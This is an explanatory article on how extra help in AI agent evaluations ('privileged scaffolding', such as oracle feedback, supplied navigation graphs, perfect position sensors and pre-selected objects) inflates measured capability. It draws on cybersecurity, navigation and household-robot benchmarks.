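# Privileged Scaffolding in Agent Evaluations: How Extra Help Distorts Measured Capability

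## What an evaluation can hand to an agent

An agent is an AI model that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result. An agent evaluation tests how well it does this, usually by scoring it on a fixed set of tasks. The deployment conditions are the information, tools, feedback and human help that the agent will have in the use that a claim covers. Evaluators often give the agent information or structure that the deployment conditions will not provide, such as the exact position of an object, a short list of the right tools, or a message confirming that the last step worked. Privileged scaffolding is a name for this extra help, and a score earned with it reflects both the agent and the help.

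### The parts of an agent evaluation

Cybersecurity tests have parts that are easy to tell apart. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, in which contestants exploit a flaw in a system to obtain a secret string called the flag. Each task has a written description of the goal and some starter files. The environment, meaning everything the agent can act on, is a Linux machine and, for some tasks, a vulnerable server on the same network. An action is a command the agent runs on the Linux machine, and an observation is the text that comes back. A program called the scorer compares the string the agent submits with the flag and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

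One step of the loop consists of three operations:

- response, action = Act(memory)
- new state, observation = Execute(old state, action)
- new memory = Update(memory, response, observation)

The state is the full condition of the environment, including where the flag is and which file contains the flaw. The agent receives only an observation, never the full state, and much privileged scaffolding consists of adding parts of the state to that observation. Feedback is the part of an observation that indicates whether an action worked. Any user's agent would get an ordinary error message, but a message confirming that a step was correct can only come from someone who already knows the answer.

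An agent's own report is not enough to determine whether it succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The remaining part is the scaffold, the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Cybench's scaffold keeps the initial prompt and the last three responses and observations in memory, which is a design decision rather than a limit of any model. Many sources use "harness" for the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines scaffolding as the instructions and tools the model works from and the harness as the loop that runs the model, but notes that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition.

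Anthropic treats the words as synonyms and adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and model together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, describe the resulting identification problem, in which one model may score higher than another because it is more able or because the harness suits it better. Some scaffolds also contain knowledge of a particular test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across several benchmarks, mostly used scaffolds that earlier researchers had built for each benchmark. The prompts in one of these scaffolds direct the agent specifically towards its benchmark's tasks.

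### Several names for one thing

"Privileged scaffolding" has no settled use, and researchers who study it mostly use other words. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming agent "oracle" signals, such as which lines the correct fix changed. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs household agents in an "assisted" mode. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "unguided" from "subtask-guided" performance. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives models "hints" drawn from worked solutions, so that problems too hard for every model become easy enough to tell the models apart.

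Of these terms, "oracle" varies the most in meaning. For the purpose of reading scores, an oracle is a source of correct information or perfect execution that is available only because the evaluator knows or controls the environment. Software testers use "test oracle" to mean the scorer, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) does the same. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), the oracle is a reference policy, a near-ideal decision-maker against which the agent is compared. It is deliberately "fair" in that it gets the same observations as the agent and never the hidden state, though it does have the simulation's true parameters.

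### Five kinds of help

The extras fall into five kinds, each with an everyday counterpart.

- Hidden state made visible: a card player can see the other players' hands.
- The target marked: someone has put a sticky note on the right book before sending a reader to the shelves.
- Actions or tools prepared for the task: a meal kit arrives with the ingredients measured out and nothing else in the box.
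- The task split into steps or hinted at: an exam problem comes in parts (a), (b) and (c), each pointing towards the next.
- A signal that shows whether a step worked or when to stop: a crossword app turns wrong letters red and plays a tune when the grid is right.

Evaluators often mix kinds of help. In SCOPER's assisted mode, an agent that needs a cup only has to name the category, and the software picks the particular cup. In the "grounded" mode, the agent has to point at the cup in one of its own camera images. But the assisted agent also has a search command that the grounded agent lacks, and the grounded agent is allowed three times as many calls. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both finding objects and pointing at them, and nobody can attribute it to the software's choice of object alone.

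Splitting a task into steps can reveal some of the answers. Cybench splits one task into five questions, the last of which is the original goal, so that guided and unguided results are comparable. In an early question, the agent has to identify the file containing the flaw that lets an intruder bypass the login. The next question names that file. In the run that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o got the file wrong, then answered every later question correctly and found the flag.

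Telling an agent whether it is succeeding can improve its results a lot, even when it seems like minor help. When Wei and colleagues told agents whether their last action had worked, success rose by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points, at least three times the gain from revealing the true states of the objects in view. Li and colleagues found something similar in software repair when they gave agents five kinds of correct information, one at a time. Each kind raised the success rate, and the most helpful was a reproduction test, which fails while the bug is present and passes once the agent has fixed it. Part of that gain probably arises because the benchmark uses the same tests to decide whether the fix counts. Regression tests, which only show whether the old features still work, helped least, so feedback doesn't always have a large effect.

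### Privileged for which claim?

Whether any of this help is privileged depends on the claimed use of the system. *Are We Measuring Anticipation?* (Mohammadi and Rowlands, 2026), an audit of tests in which software predicts a person's next action from video, sets three conditions for calling an input privileged. The system does not get it directly from its ordinary inputs at that moment. The evaluators take it from annotations or another source that the claimed use would lack. And a system without that source would have to estimate it from what it observes. The paper's example is a correct list of the actions a person has performed so far, which is privileged if the finished product will have only a camera but ordinary if it will receive a reliable log of those actions.

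A web page has a machine-readable structure, the document object model (DOM), in which buttons and text fields appear as separate elements. Some browser agents read the DOM, while others work from screenshots. Anthropic's browser product can do either, so a test that supplies the DOM gives it nothing it will lack in real use. The same test would be a poor guide to how well a screenshot-only agent will perform, because the agent could skip much of the grounding, which is the work of turning an intention such as "press the search button" into the exact object, page element or point to act on. If both agents completed 60% of the tasks, "60% of web tasks" would be an accurate report for Anthropic's product, but the report for the screenshot-only agent would also need to state that the page structure was supplied.

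### The assistance gap

The plainest measure of help is a comparison of two results on the same tasks, one with a stated piece of help and one without it:

assistance gap = assisted score − unassisted score

The unit is the percentage point. Suppose an agent has to find a target, act on it and check the result. It finds the target 40% of the time, acts correctly 75% of the time and checks correctly 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, it succeeds in 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 24% of tasks. Now the evaluators supply the target. The first factor becomes 1, and the agent succeeds in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of tasks. The assistance gap is 36 points, and the agent has not become better at anything. (Real stages often depend on one another, which limits how far anyone can correct a score by multiplying.)

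The gap depends on which step the help goes to. Perfect checking would raise the same agent's success rate only from 24% to 30%. Help can also reverse a ranking. Without help, a rival that finds the target 80% of the time, acts correctly only 50% of the time, and checks as well as the first agent would succeed in 32% of tasks and win by 8 points. With the target supplied to both agents, the rival would succeed in 40% of tasks and lose by 20 points.

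Measured gaps vary just as much. On videos of people making breakfast, Mohammadi and Rowlands got 30.3% of predictions right from a list of past actions recognised by other software, and 62.3% from the correct list. That is a gap of 32.0 points, but they had trained a separate model for each condition. When they gave the correct list to the model trained on recognised actions, its score rose to 44.9%, a gap of 14.6 points. The smaller gap is more like an assistance gap in an agent test, where the model usually stays the same and only the help changes. With separately trained models, the gap was 7.7 points on videos of salad-making and 0.4 on Assembly101, a dataset of assembly work, which is compatible with no gap. Better recognition software also narrowed the gap on the breakfast videos. These results are about prediction, not agents, but an agent that would have found the target anyway should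 likewise gain little from a marker.

### Scores that are too low

A test can also understate a model's ability if the prompts, tools, budget or scaffold fail to draw it out. The amount by which it does so is called the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), three organisations that evaluate advanced models, with diagnosing this problem. It concludes that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the ability was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration.

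A larger budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, can by itself greatly raise an agent's measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows this in cybersecurity by estimating the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still climbing when the budget runs out. On a health benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

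Good elicitation and privileged help can look alike, since both add things to the scaffold. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. Help is privileged if the eventual user couldn't provide it without knowing the solution. A standing instruction to work in steps is not privileged, but a list of the steps for the task at hand, written by somebody who has solved it, is. Choosing the best of several answers is privileged if the chooser has access to the answer key.

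Missing information can also lower a score. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) concerns models that write configuration files for computing infrastructure. After a round of repairs, GPT-4o still failed an automatic policy check on 14 tasks. It passed 11 of them once the researchers put the text of the policy into the prompt. The policy required particular labels that the task descriptions never mentioned, such as the name "example" for a storage bucket. These failures seem to be due to an information gap, because no human engineer could have guessed the labels either. But six other tasks, which had failed at an earlier validation stage, also passed when the prompt included the policy text. For those, the text may have worked as a hint.

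Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) or a limit on requests can stop an agent that could otherwise do the work, so a person who clears the obstacle makes the measurement more accurate. In their own trial, an agent built an iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were. Supplying something the agent should have remembered is nearer to giving a hint than to clearing a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues warn that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless testers document such interventions carefully.

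### Help in training, help for the grader, and leaked answers

The nearest phrase in print to "privileged scaffolding" comes from research on training robots. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) train simulated robots with extra sensors that the finished robots will lack. In one set-up, the training software uses camera images while a robot learns to pick up a block, but the robot must later do it by touch and by sensing its own joints. The test removes the cameras, so the score measures the robot as its users will have it, however much help it had in training. Training with such help can also lower performance once the help is gone. Mohammadi and Rowlands's breakfast model, trained on correct lists of actions, scored 23.8% when it had to use recognised lists, while the model trained on recognised lists scored 30.3%.

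Privileged information can also go to the grader. Zhou and colleagues use language models to grade the work of other models and give the graders material such as reference solutions or rating guidelines. On RewardBench, a test for graders, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the response that people preferred in 94.4% of cases with guidelines and 88.1% without them. The models under test never see this material, so their task gets no easier. Zhou and colleagues also turn solutions into hints for the models under test, and those hints are privileged scaffolding.

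Leaked answers are harder to separate from privileged scaffolding. If a benchmark's solutions were in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes this from "solution contamination", in which an agent gets information during the test that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that a realistic setting would not offer. Solution contamination affects a score in the same way as privileged scaffolding, but is unintentional. Evaluators can measure the effect of either with an ablation, which removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. They close the leak or withdraw the help, then run the tasks again. An ablation cannot remove answers that the model learned in training, so evaluators need tasks that the model has never seen.

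## Navigation robots given a map and their exact position

A robot that works in people's homes has to find its way through rooms it has never seen. Researchers mostly train and test this skill in simulators built from three-dimensional scans of real buildings. A simulator holds the building's full layout and the robot's exact position, so researchers can easily give both to the agent. They have measured the effect of this help in two tasks. In vision-and-language navigation, the agent follows written directions, such as "cross the hall, pass the kitchen and stop at the piano". In point-goal navigation, it has to reach a spot given as coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west of its starting point.

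### Directions on a graph of viewpoints

Much of the work on following written directions builds on Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset from 2018. Its 90 buildings come from Matterport3D, a collection in which each building was photographed with a panoramic camera from about 117 fixed spots. Each spot is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if an agent could walk between them. The 3D reconstruction was used to find obstacles between nodes, and the edges were then checked by hand. At each node, the agent sees the whole panorama and picks a neighbouring node, on average 2.25 metres away. The simulator then switches to the panorama from that node. A route takes four to six hops.

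Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, named three assumptions behind this set-up:

- Known topology: the graph shows the agent which spots it can reach, even in a test building it has never visited.
- Oracle navigation: every hop succeeds, as if a perfect driver had steered around the furniture.
- Perfect localization: the agent always has its exact position and heading. Many agents use them to work out the direction and distance of each neighbouring node.

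Together, these aids reduce the task to searching a graph with the help of pictures. Krantz and colleagues therefore moved the same routes and directions into a continuous version of the buildings, now usually called R2R-CE. The agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right 15 degrees, or stop. It sees colour and depth through one forward-facing camera and receives no graph, position or heading. The average route takes about 56 actions, and the agent can get stuck on obstacles, which could not happen on the graph.

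### Scores on and off the graph

The success rate of an agent that ignores both the pictures and the directions gives a first indication of how much the graph helped. On the graph, an agent that picked a random heading and kept going reached the goal in 16.3% of episodes. In the continuous version, an agent that picked a random heading, took 37 steps forward and stopped succeeded in about 3%. Krantz and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, but a difference is to be expected, because on the graph the agent could stop only at nodes, every goal was also a node, and no wall could block the way.

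They also trained a model for the continuous version that saw the images but never the directions. It succeeded in 17% of episodes, matching what a random walker had achieved on the graph without any training. The same model with directions succeeded in only 20%. A low score on the graph could therefore be almost no evidence of whether an agent understood language.

Their best model succeeded in 32% of episodes in unseen buildings, with an average of 88 actions. To compare it with agents that used the graph, they converted its paths into hops and submitted them to the original benchmark's leaderboard. The measure they compared was success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for a roundabout route:

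SPL = average over all episodes of S × l / max(p, l)

Here S is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the goal (usually within 3 metres in tasks with written directions) and 0 if it doesn't, and l and p are the lengths of the shortest path and the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent walks 12.5 metres to the goal, the episode scores 0.8. If the agent stops too far from the goal, the episode scores 0, however efficient its path was.

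The converted paths scored 0.21. An agent with a similar architecture that used the graph in both training and testing scored 0.38, and the best agent on the leaderboard scored 0.47.

Some of this difference comes from the comparison itself. Roughly 20% of the original routes are not navigable in the continuous buildings. Krantz and colleagues had left these routes out of their version, and their model could not normally succeed on them. Some cross holes in the 3D reconstruction, and others cross places where somebody moved a chair or closed a door between photographs. Paths through areas with few viewpoints also convert badly into hops. On the validation routes, the unnavigable routes and the poor conversion together lowered the model's score by about 0.10 SPL. Adding that back to the leaderboard score gives about 0.31, which reduces the gap with the similar architecture from 0.17 to about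 0.07 and the gap with the best agent to about 0.16.

The graph agents therefore still did better, but these differences don't isolate the effect of the assistance. Nearly all the agents that followed the original R2R work saw full panoramas, whereas the continuous agent had one camera with a 90-degree view and had never trained on the graph. Krantz and colleagues suggested that the older scores "may be inflated", and their evidence supports that claim better than it supports any exact figure for the inflation.

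### The perfect "GPS and compass"

Point-goal navigation allows a cleaner test because researchers can remove one piece of help and leave the others. In the standard version, an ideal "GPS+Compass" sensor gives the agent its exact position and heading after every step, so the agent can always calculate where the goal lies relative to itself. No such device exists for ordinary buildings, where real GPS is usually too imprecise. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) point out in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* that the sensor also makes it trivial for the agent to recognise when it has reached the goal.

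Agents with the ideal sensor, noise-free cameras and exact movements succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge then made the task more realistic by removing the sensor and adding noise to the camera images and to the movements, so that a command to turn 30 degrees produced a range of angles. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that the success rate of such agents fell to 0.3%.

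That drop of more than 99 points mixes several changes. Datta and colleagues had separated two of them by training agents for each combination of exact or noisy movement, with and without the sensor. Their success rates were:

| | With exact position | Without position |
|---|---|---|
| Exact movements | 94.8% | 9.9% |
| Noisy movements | 92.4% | 2.8% |

Almost all of the collapse came from the missing position. Removing the position sensor lowered the agent's score by about 85 points when movements were exact and about 90 when they were noisy. With the sensor, noisy movements lowered the score by only 2.4 points. Camera noise also had little effect, as Zhao and colleagues got 97% with the perfect sensor and both kinds of noise.

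The agents without a position still got close to the goal, ending about 1.6 metres away on average when their movements were exact, but the test required them to stop within 0.2 metres. Datta and colleagues introduced a second measure, SoftSPL, which replaces the all-or-nothing S in the SPL formula with the share of the starting distance that the agent has covered. On that measure, the agent without the sensor scored 0.73 and the agent with it 0.87. The sensor helped most in determining when to stop.

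### Replacing the sensor with an estimate

A robot can estimate its own movement by comparing what its camera sees before and after each step. This is called visual odometry. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a neural network takes two consecutive images with depth and estimates how far the robot moved forwards and sideways and how much it turned. The robot then updates its estimate of the goal's position:

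new goal estimate = H × old goal estimate

H is the change of coordinates that corresponds to the estimated movement. If the goal was 5 metres straight ahead and the robot has moved forward 0.25 metres, the new estimate is 4.75 metres straight ahead. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so errors can build up. At a distance of 5 metres, a heading error of 3 degrees puts the estimated goal about 26 centimetres to one side, most of the 36 centimetres that this version of the task allows.

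Zhao and colleagues trained the odometry network on a million pairs of images and combined it with a navigation policy (the part that chooses actions) that had learned with the perfect sensor. The combined system succeeded in 69.8% of the challenge's test episodes, even though the policy had not been retrained. A little further training raised this to 71.7%, compared with 64.5% for the previous best system.

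Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) took the same idea further in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*. They trained a policy that reached 99.8% success with noisy images and movements but true position, then kept it fixed and improved only the odometry. With the first version of the odometry, trained on 500,000 image pairs, the policy reached 64.0% success. Adding information about the action the robot had just taken, along with mirrored and reversed copies of the images, raised this to 77.0%. Using 5 million image pairs and a larger network raised it to 96.0%, which shrank the assistance gap between true and estimated position from 35.8 points to 3.8. On the test episodes of the 2021 challenge, the complete system scored 94% success and 0.74 SPL.

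(That SPL is better than it looks. Partsey and colleagues also tested a planner that had the true map, and even it managed only about 0.84, because noisy movements pushed it off the shortest path.)

The recovery shows that the original 99.6% was a fairly good measure of how well the policy could steer when given its position. It was a poor measure of a complete robot, because a robot without the ideal sensor would have failed almost every time. Engineers could build the missing component separately, and the high score with the sensor was useful evidence that building it would be worthwhile. Concluding from the 0.3% that the agents could not navigate would have been just as misleading as treating the 99.6% as the success rate of a complete robot.

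### Continuous environments in 2025 and 2026

Success rates for following written directions without the supplied graph have more than doubled since 2020. In R2R-CE's unseen buildings, the best model of Krantz and colleagues succeeded in 32% of episodes. StreamVLN, a 2025 system, reached 56.9% with one colour camera. According to the *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026), MELIOR-N reached 70.5%, with an SPL of 0.65, also using a single forward-facing colour camera. MELIOR-N reached 60.9% on RxR-CE, a benchmark with longer routes and more detailed directions.

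Many other agents now build their own graph. In *Dynamic Topology Awareness* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses depth images to propose waypoints, which are places it could walk to. If a proposed waypoint is close to an existing node, the agent merges the two, and otherwise it adds a new node. The merging distance is normally 0.5 metres but shrinks to as little as 0.25 metres where the waypoints lie in many different directions, as at a junction. This agent succeeded in 58.6% of R2R-CE's unseen episodes. When Peng and colleagues used the shorter distance everywhere, the graph grew by about a third and success fell to 56.4%. The Matterport3D photographers had already set the node spacing for every agent that used the original graph, so researchers could not use the older benchmark to see that spacing affects success.

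An agent that chooses among waypoints can do much better than one that chooses each small movement, even when it has to find the waypoints itself. In *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two agents around the same core network. One chose waypoints and left the walking to a simple controller, so it needed only 5 to 20 decisions per route. The other chose each small step and turn, which could take hundreds of decisions. After learning from demonstrations, the first succeeded in 65.1% of episodes and the second in 31.1%. Further training by trial and error raised the first to 68.1% but the second only to 31.7%. The waypoints gave the first agent no privileged information, because it predicted them from its own images. StreamVLN also took small steps to reach its 56.9%, so a larger model can make up for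 much of the difference.

A supplied graph still makes the task easier. The method in *P³Nav* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 76% of unseen episodes when the simulator provided the waypoints and 62% when the agent predicted them in the continuous version. On the longer RxR routes, the figures were 69.2% and 58.0%. The graph may not explain all of these differences, because the continuous simulator's images are also more distorted than the original photographs.

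Continuous environments still give agents some help. In the simulator, the agent in *SpaceVLN* (2026) receives its position and heading as inputs, which Krantz and colleagues had removed. In R2R-CE, an agent that bumps into an obstacle can slide along it. Partsey and colleagues note that sliding made simulated skills transfer less well to real robots. RxR-CE forbids sliding and increases the agent's radius from 0.10 to 0.18 metres, as *SC²-WM* (2026) explains. Neither benchmark simulates a walking robot's joints or gait, so *SpikingVLA* (2026) also uses VLN-CE-Isaac, which does.

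Some remaining benchmark errors lower the scores. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) tested its agent on the English part of RxR-CE, where 99 of 3,669 episodes had goals that the agent could not reach on the navigation mesh, the simulator's record of walkable floor. Excluding these episodes raised the agent's success rate from 40.8% to 41.9%. This is the same problem as the non-navigable routes of 2020, on a much smaller scale.

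### Can real software stand in for the oracle?

People who use the graph or the ideal sensor can reasonably argue that robots already have software for simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map and tracks the robot's position on it, and other software that steers around obstacles over short distances. A benchmark could then assume that both work and concentrate on the harder problem of understanding directions. Krantz and colleagues accept that choosing waypoints may well be the right job for the language-guided part of a robot. But they respond that the supporting software is far from perfect, and an agent has to learn the software's limits, such as when a chosen waypoint is unreachable. An agent that has only moved between the graph's nodes has had no chance to learn these limits.

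The point-goal results test the part of this defence that concerns position. The crudest substitute for true position is dead reckoning, in which the agent assumes that every command worked exactly. Datta and colleagues found that it succeeded 31.1% of the time with exact movements, because a single collision threw off every later estimate, and 2.3% of the time with noisy ones. A conventional robotics pipeline that used ORB-SLAM2, an existing SLAM program, succeeded about 70% of the time in both conditions. With noisy movements, it easily beat Datta and colleagues' own learned odometry, which managed only 6.0%. But the pipeline's SPL was 0.27, compared with 0.65 for the agent with true position. Datta and colleagues attribute the long routes to the pipeline's planner, which made a random move about one time in ten, so the low SPL is weak evidence about how well SLAM itself worked.

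Partsey and colleagues' 96.0% is the best evidence for the defence, since it is only 3.8 points below the result with true position. However, they had trained the odometry on scans from the same collection as the test buildings. When they moved the system to Matterport3D buildings, success fell to 94.4% with true position and to 79.4% with estimated position, which widened the assistance gap to 15.0 points. So the defence was largely right about what engineers could build, but how much success drops when a robot has to estimate its position depends on where the robot goes, and a score with perfect position doesn't measure that drop.

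Tests on physical robots are still few and small. Partsey and colleagues ran their system on a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot, without adapting it to the real world. It succeeded in one of nine episodes but covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average. Stopping in the right place seemed to be the hardest part, as it had been for the simulated agents without a sensor. Li and colleagues show their agent following directions on a real robot but give no success rate, and Ye and colleagues leave physical robots to future work. SpaceVLN's developers ran 50 indoor episodes on a wheeled robot.

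The *X-Nav Technical Report* describes a humanoid robot that navigates indoors and outdoors. Part of its training data came from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the site where the robot would work. Training on this data is ordinary preparation if the claim is about that site, and a warehouse owner could reasonably pay for it. It would be privileged help if the claim were about buildings the robot has never seen, for which the R2R-CE score is more relevant evidence.

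Exact position can likewise become a standard feature of a robot. Datta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers wanted to run point-goal agents on a real robot but found its wheel counters and motion sensors too noisy, so they fitted an expensive laser scanner to supply the position. A simulated test with precise position is close to deployment conditions for a robot sold with that scanner, but a fair test of a cheap robot with only a camera would use estimated position.

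## Household robots given named objects and perfect movements

A household robot has to pick things up, open cupboards and wash dishes, and researchers often divide this work between two programs. A planner decides what to do next, and an executor turns each decision into movements of the wheels, arm and gripper. The planner is now often a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Many household benchmarks test only the planner and supply a simulated executor that carries out the planner's commands without error. Some also choose the exact object for the planner, or report whether its last action worked.

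SCOPER-bench, the household benchmark from Wei and colleagues, measures this help in the most detail, because it adds and removes several kinds of help on the same tasks.

### The planner and the executor

The benchmark has 870 tasks in two simulators of furnished homes, 420 in BEHAVIOR and 450 in ProcTHOR. In some tasks the instruction spells out the job, such as washing a bowl and putting it in the cabinet. In others the agent has to discover the job from its camera images. For instance, an agent told to make sure that everything in a room is switched off and closed has to notice the running tap. In a third group, something has already gone wrong or will go wrong partway through the task. Composite tasks combine two or three jobs.

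The agent acts by calling skills such as "navigate to", "pick up", "open" and "wipe", which an executor carries out using fixed rules. The executor finds a walkable route with a standard search algorithm. To pick up a cup, it changes the cup's recorded position so that the cup moves with the robot, without simulating fingers closing around the handle.

After each walk or scan, the agent receives up to eight images, and after each manipulation it receives one image from before and one from after. The accompanying text indicates only that the call has finished, even when the executor rejected it, so the agent has to use the images to tell whether, for example, a drawer opened. An episode succeeds only if the agent itself decides to stop and the simulator's final state meets every goal.

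Two checks make it hard to blame low scores on faulty tasks. A scripted "teacher" with access to the full simulator state completed every task. Ten people who had not helped design the tasks also attempted them, with the same images, commands and call limits as the models. They failed in 78 of 1,740 episodes, a success rate of about 95%, and Wei and colleagues traced none of the failures to an ambiguous instruction.

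### Naming an object and pointing at it

In the assisted mode, the agent names only a category, and the executor chooses an object when several match. It favours the one the agent has just dealt with and the one the task's designers had in mind. If a kitchen has four drawers and the task concerns one of them, an agent that asks for "drawer" can be sent to the right one without having told them apart. In 46.9% of the tasks, the home contains several objects of a target category. The executor's preference is privileged help, since no robot in a real home has a list of objects designated in advance. But the agent still has to work out for itself that a dish needs washing.

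In the grounded mode, the agent has to point at the object in one of its own images. The executor acts on whichever object covers that pixel, and a point that lands on no object wastes the call. This mode also lacks the search command and has three times as many calls.

Wei and colleagues ran ten models three times each. Four of them (Embodied-R1.5, RoboBrain2.5-8B, RynnBrain11-9B and Molmo2-ER-4B) were built for robots, and the other six are general models.

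| | Assisted (%) | Grounded (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.4 | 95.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1 | 36.6 | −5.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 27.7 | 23.9 | −3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6 | 19.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 15.1 | −3.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.5 | 2.1 | −6.4 |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 8.2 | 3.3 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.9 | 2.1 | −5.8 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 5.8 | 3.0 | −2.8 |
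| RynnBrain11-9B | 3.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

Every model scored lower in the grounded mode despite the larger budget. GPT-6 Astra and InternVL3.5-8B lost similar numbers of points, but GPT-6 Astra kept 87% of its assisted score, while InternVL3.5-8B kept only a quarter.

The ranking changed too. Wei and colleagues measure the change with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

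tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ten models make 45 pairs, of which 38 kept their order between the two modes and 7 swapped, so tau is (38 − 7) / 45, or 0.69. The top four models stayed in the same order, and all seven swaps were among the six weakest. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, fell from fifth place to ninth. These six models scored within 1.2 points of one another in the grounded mode, so chance may explain some of the swaps.

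For the strongest models, part of the loss probably comes from difficulty telling similar objects apart. On tasks with several objects of a target category, GPT-6 Astra lost 8.9 points, compared with 5.5 over all tasks. The eight models below the top two did not show this pattern. In a separate test, the models received images from the teacher's successful runs and had to point at an object the task required. GPT-6 Astra was correct 88.0% of the time and the weakest model 70.1%. Most errors were misses, and choosing the wrong object of the right category accounted for at most 2.1% of any model's answers. The weaker models' losses are therefore more likely to come from failing to find objects and from aiming badly.

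### What correct information adds

In the assisted mode, Wei and colleagues also gave the agents one kind of correct information at a time, keeping everything else unchanged. For "oracle perception", the simulator supplied a text description of every visible object, including its rough position in the image and whether it was open, switched on or dirty. This raised success by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points. "Oracle verification", the message about whether the last action had worked, added the 6.8 to 12.4 points mentioned earlier, even though it did not suggest what to do next.

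The verification message helped weak models most. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 42.1% to about 49% and Molmo2-ER-4B's from 2.6% to about 15%. The ten models stayed in the same order, but GPT-6 Astra's score fell from sixteen times Molmo2-ER-4B's to a little over three times. A benchmark that gives this feedback to every model would make the models look much more alike.

The way agents fail suggests why the message helps so much. Without it, agents stopped before finishing the job in 30% to 55% of failed episodes and ran out of calls in the rest. About a third of failed episodes contained the same call at least three times in a row. With the message, an agent can retry a failed grasp or move on once it learns that the tap is off, though such repetition still occurred in 22% to 26% of failed episodes. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that judging outcomes is a more important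 skill than perception. The verification message gives the agent the information it most needs, while the descriptions include many objects irrelevant to the task.

Without running the agents again, the researchers calculated how much perfect stopping would add. From the records of failed episodes, they counted those in which every goal had been met at some moment but the agent carried on or later undid its work. Stopping at that moment would have turned these episodes into successes and added 9.0 to 11.7 points, bringing GPT-6 Astra to at most about 54%. The calculation doesn't include gains from episodes in which the agent stopped too early, because the records don't show whether it would have finished.

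Ordinary software can replace some of the oracle's help, much as learned odometry replaced the perfect position sensor for navigation robots. Wei and colleagues built a scaffold that uses no privileged information. It records what the agent has seen, lists unfinished requirements, compares the images from before and after each action, and limits repeated attempts. With it, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 18.5% to 37.3%, a bigger gain than any of the oracles gave that model, while using 1.41 times as many tokens. GPT-6 Astra gained only 4.8 points. The scores without this scaffold therefore reflect an elicitation gap as well as privileged help, and both affected Qwen3.8-27B's score in the assisted mode.

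### The same chore with the failure switched off

The executor makes no mistakes of its own, but Wei and colleagues deliberately make something go wrong partway through 180 of the tasks: an object slips from the gripper, a door opens only a little, the robot walks to the wrong object, or a clean bowl becomes dirty again. Each of these tasks has a matching version with the same home, instruction and starting state in which nothing goes wrong. The matching versions don't count towards the main score. An agent that completes the trouble-free version and fails the other evidently can do the chore but could not recover from the problem.

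GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.8% of the trouble-free twins and 59.6% of the tasks with failures, a loss of about 13 points. Molmo2-ER-4B lost only 2.2 points, but it often failed before reaching the planned failure, so the smaller loss doesn't show that it was better at recovering. Wei and colleagues therefore also report the success rate among episodes in which the planned failure happened. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra recovered 70.8% of the time and Molmo2-ER-4B 16.4%.

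Every model recovered best when a door or drawer had opened or closed only partly, which repeating the command often fixes. After a slipped grasp, a walk to the wrong object or a change in the scene, the six weakest models recovered at most 12.5% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for GPT-6 Astra. The figures for individual kinds of failure are rough because most kinds have only 20 tasks.

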